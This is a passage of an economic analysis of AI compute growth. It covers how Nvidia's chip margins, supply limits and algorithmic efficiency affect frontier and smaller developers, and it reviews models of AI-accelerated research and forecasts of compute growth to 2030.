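### Current growth rates

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth factors multiply too. If a developer's chips can do four times as much calculation as a year ago and its methods need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

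The growth rate of physical compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. Training runs can grow faster than the stock because developers also train for longer and use a larger share of their chips for one run.

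The last row of the table uses a slower rate for the years after 2028. That rate comes from a discussion of Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay that predicts compute growth will fall once investors stop increasing their spending. All four rows assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is in the middle of a wide range of estimates. Because the two rates multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

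| What is growing | Physical compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share of growth from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | 5× | 15× | 41% |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4× | 12× | 44% |
| The world's stock | 3× | 9× | 50% |
| Possible rate after 2028 | 1.55× | 4.7× | 71% |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough idea of how much additional effective compute improves capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. By that estimate, 1.4 times as much effective compute adds about 2.2 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gain of 2.2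 points is about two months of progress at that rate.

### If chip output is fixed

If suppliers cannot make more chips, a lower margin only moves income from Nvidia to its customers, and capability barely changes. Physical compute grows as before, and the reward for saving it stays the same. This holds even if chip output is growing quickly, as long as Nvidia's price doesn't affect the growth rate.

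The market of 2026 was close to this case. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes how Google, Amazon and Meta moved their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process while Nvidia was moving parts of its newest systems there. TSMC had not prepared for so much demand at once. Some customers were also using AI much faster than planned. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

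### If suppliers can make more chips

Now suppose that suppliers can expand at constant cost and that developers have enough data centres and power for the extra chips. A lower margin then increases physical compute:

1. The price of a chip-hour falls by 30%, from $2.00 to $1.40.
2. A developer with a budget of $10 billion buys 7.1 billion chip-hours instead of 5 billion, or 43% more.
3. With the same methods, its effective compute is also 43% higher.

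Algorithmic efficiency that triples each year rises by 43% in about four months. But the developer's physical compute is also growing. If the two together raise its effective compute twelvefold a year, the cheaper chips let it reach each capability level about seven weeks sooner.

The developer gets this gain only once. Its compute then grows from a higher starting point at the same rate as before, unless the margin keeps falling.

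The size of the gain also depends on how the developer changes its budget. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer buys 20% more compute, worth about two months of efficiency progress, while at 1.5 it buys 71% more, worth about six months. These figures assume it does as much efficiency research as it would have at the old price.

A lower Nvidia margin could not reduce costs by much more than 30%. In the earlier H100 example, a 30% fall in the owner's cost requires Nvidia's gross margin to drop from 75% to about 27%. For the quarter to October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion, a gross margin of 73.4% and operating expenses of $5.8 billion. With a margin of about 28% on the same number of chips, Nvidia would have covered those expenses, which include designing new chips, but made no operating profit.

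A one-off gain in compute saves more time when compute grows slowly. In the discussion of Nesov's essay, one participant considered a future in which budgets stay flat and compute grows only because chips improve, by 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, 2,000-fold growth would take 22.5 years. Removing all avoidable chip margins, which the participant put at no more than 60% of a training system's cost, would save 2.8 of those years. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that 90% of a server's price is gross margin. Another comment put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost, which would reduce the saving to about ten months.

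### If high prices redirect research

A high margin could still speed up progress if it led developers to improve their methods enough. If the margin made compute 1.4 times as expensive, a developer with a fixed budget would get 29% less. To match the effective compute it would have had with cheaper chips after one year, the developer would have to raise its efficiency 4.2-fold (3 × 1.4) instead of threefold. If it had three years to catch up, it would need about 3.4-fold a year (3 × 1.4^(1/3)), and over five years about 3.2-fold a year.

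This calculation assumes that the price rises once and stays there, that physical compute otherwise grows as before, and that the new methods work equally well at any scale. Until the catch-up period ends, the developer has less effective compute than it would have had without the price rise. To make up for the lost compute, the high price must bring every future method forward by nearly four months.

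How much extra research this takes depends on how research turns into efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume in a rough calibration that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. In the simplest model that fits, efficiency is proportional to the total research done so far. Catching up in one year would then take 60% more research than the developer had planned, and catching up in three years would take 42% more.

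Energy patents responded much less than that. By Popp's estimate, a 40% rise in energy prices would increase patents by about 13%, and only half of that increase would come within four years. Even if a developer did 13% more efficiency research from the first day, after three years its efficiency would be only about 12% higher than with cheaper chips, and its effective compute would still be 20% lower.

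Breaking even in three years would require research to rise roughly in proportion to the price. In the car study by Aghion and colleagues, patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars responded that strongly to fuel prices, but the equivalent in AI is switching to another chip. Patents on cleaner combustion engines, the closer match to more efficient algorithms, responded less than a third as much.

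Higher chip prices would also make the extra research more expensive. Tadepalli, an economist whose model of AI research appears below, cites an estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If compute costs 1.4 times as much, each unit of research costs about a quarter more, so 42% more research requires 77% more money. If the total budget is fixed, the extra money has to come from training or from serving customers.

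AI developers might respond more strongly than car makers did, and a single neglected method that doubled efficiency would more than offset a 1.4-fold price rise. But the high price would account only for the gains from developers using that method earlier than they otherwise would have.

### Where suppliers' profits go

The money developers pay toward a supplier's high margin can return to AI, depending on how the supplier uses it. NVIDIA returned $37.0 billion to shareholders through share buybacks and dividends in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year. Shareholders may invest some of this in other AI companies, but they can also spend it on anything else.

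Nvidia also invests in its customers. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that Huang defended investing billions of dollars in AI companies as a way to ensure that the leading models run on Nvidia's chips. A summary of the same earnings call by the investment site Alpha Spread says Nvidia expected up to $500 billion of free cash flow over the coming years to use on its supply chain, share buybacks and stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

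Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia invests $2 billion of its profit in the developer in exchange for shares. If the developer spends that on chips too, it gets 20% more of them. Nvidia collects its margin from every customer but invests in only a few. Its investments could therefore increase compute at the frontier while smaller developers, which pay the same margin but receive no investment, get less compute.

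Spending on new capacity could eventually help every developer. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a high margin cut chip sales by a factor of 1.4 but paid for enough new factories to raise annual sales growth to 2.7-fold, sales would catch up to where they would otherwise have been after a little over four years. It is unclear whether Nvidia's supply contracts have any such effect.

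Profits also pay for the design of better chips. A participant in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* argued that if spending on AI chips stopped growing, semiconductor research would stop growing too, and chips would improve more slowly. A large cut in Nvidia's margin could have a similar effect, but the margin could fall a long way first, because its operating expenses in the quarter to October 2025 were only about a seventh of its gross profit.

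### The frontier and smaller developers

More efficient methods also let developers with little compute reach capability levels that the leaders passed earlier. This can happen much faster than progress at the frontier. For each of several capability levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* traces how little training compute a model needed to reach it over time. On a weighted average, the requirement fell about 60-fold a year, which means that it halved every two months. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

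The 60-fold figure is probably too high. One reader of the same essay called it an overestimate but also thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress. Smaller developers can distil larger models, and models can improve on benchmarks without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example of distillation in DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train, excluding the compute already used to train BERT.

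Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train. With chip prices unchanged, training an equally capable model a year later would cost about $333 million if the compute requirement fell threefold, $100 million if it fell tenfold, and $17 million if it fell 60-fold. If chip margins made compute 1.4 times as expensive, a smaller developer with a fixed budget would have to wait nearly four months longer to afford such a model at the slowest of these rates, and one month longer at the fastest.

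Who benefits therefore depends on the kind of research that high prices encourage. More distillation would make existing capabilities cheaper without advancing the frontier. A better training method would advance the frontier, and smaller developers would benefit too if they could copy it. A frontier developer's lead would grow if it kept the method secret, or if the method only worked well at very large scale.

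Wider access also has risks. Epoch AI warns that soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices might have enough compute to train such models themselves.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The break-even calculation treats research effort as something developers choose. But AI models now do part of the research, and more efficient methods let the same chips run more of these AI researchers. A small efficiency gain could therefore compound. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same.

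*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, models AI research as many tasks that all contribute to progress. In the model, "capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must be spread over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

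Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, so each doubling of accumulated research multiplies efficiency by about 2.1. An explosion requires a ratio above one. The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is much closer to that threshold.

An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli does not treat this figure as a probability because the data are too weak. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the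 slowest.

In the model, whether an explosion happens depends on how much efficiency each doubling of research yields. Expensive chips could speed up efficiency research, but doing more research doesn't change the yield per doubling. To cause an explosion, high prices would have to direct researchers towards more productive questions, a choice the model leaves out. The number of chips affects when an explosion happens, but not whether it does. If high prices cut that number by a factor of 1.4, progress from any given level of technology would be slower by at most the same factor.

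The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli names as a major limitation.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked a similar question with a simpler model. In their basic version, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms, while human labour and training compute stay fixed. A 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds 6.5 points to the ECI, so they calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

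Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the benefit of each extra point is rising, so the average could understate the latest value.

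They also describe an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some cheap improvements but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. If that holds generally, running more agents on the same chips would not speed up efficiency research for long.

Neither paper models chip pricing. A version of Cunningham and colleagues' model comes close, because in it more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. A constant markup would not change whether this loop sustains itself, since a 10% larger budget buys 10% more chips at any constant price. But when applied to a single company, the model assumes that the company's purchases don't noticeably raise prices. Purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic probably did raise rental prices in 2026, which weakens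 the loop because each extra dollar buys less compute.

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to the argument about chip margins. It suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, they might instead find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues call this directed technical change and leave it to future work. Only a lasting shortage would probably have this effect, since a 1.4-fold price rise delays a developer's compute growth by only a few months.

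### Forecasts of compute growth

Epoch AI writes that the increases in training compute and its cost "appear set to continue through 2030", and companies are already building data centres for it. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

Others at Epoch AI have been more cautious. In a 2025 newsletter article, they argued that investors would want to see returns before paying for each larger step, and that each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to the time this takes. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. They therefore expected a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2035, five years later than the trend implied.

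Spending has not slowed so far. The article put OpenAI's compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025 and its growth at 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. The article also acknowledged that strong demand can shorten construction times, since the first Colossus data centre took only 122 days to build.

The world's supply of chips is a more serious limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from about $1 trillion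 in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, it will take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute. Such a success looks more likely now than when Nesov wrote the essay. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

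These forecasts can be reconciled. The compute used in frontier training runs can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a few more years as leading developers take a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. That growth will probably slow around 2030 unless AI has by then raised economic growth enough to pay for a much faster expansion.

A slowdown could also reduce chip margins. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay expected most of Nvidia's margin to disappear by 2030, which would make data centres with its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. If physical compute grew only 1.55-fold a year while efficiency still tripled, a 30% fall in the price of compute would bring progress forward by nearly three months. Efficiency growth might slow too, since much of it has depended on larger training runs. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, as Tillman calculated for a fixed amount of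 compute, the same price cut would bring progress forward by about four months.
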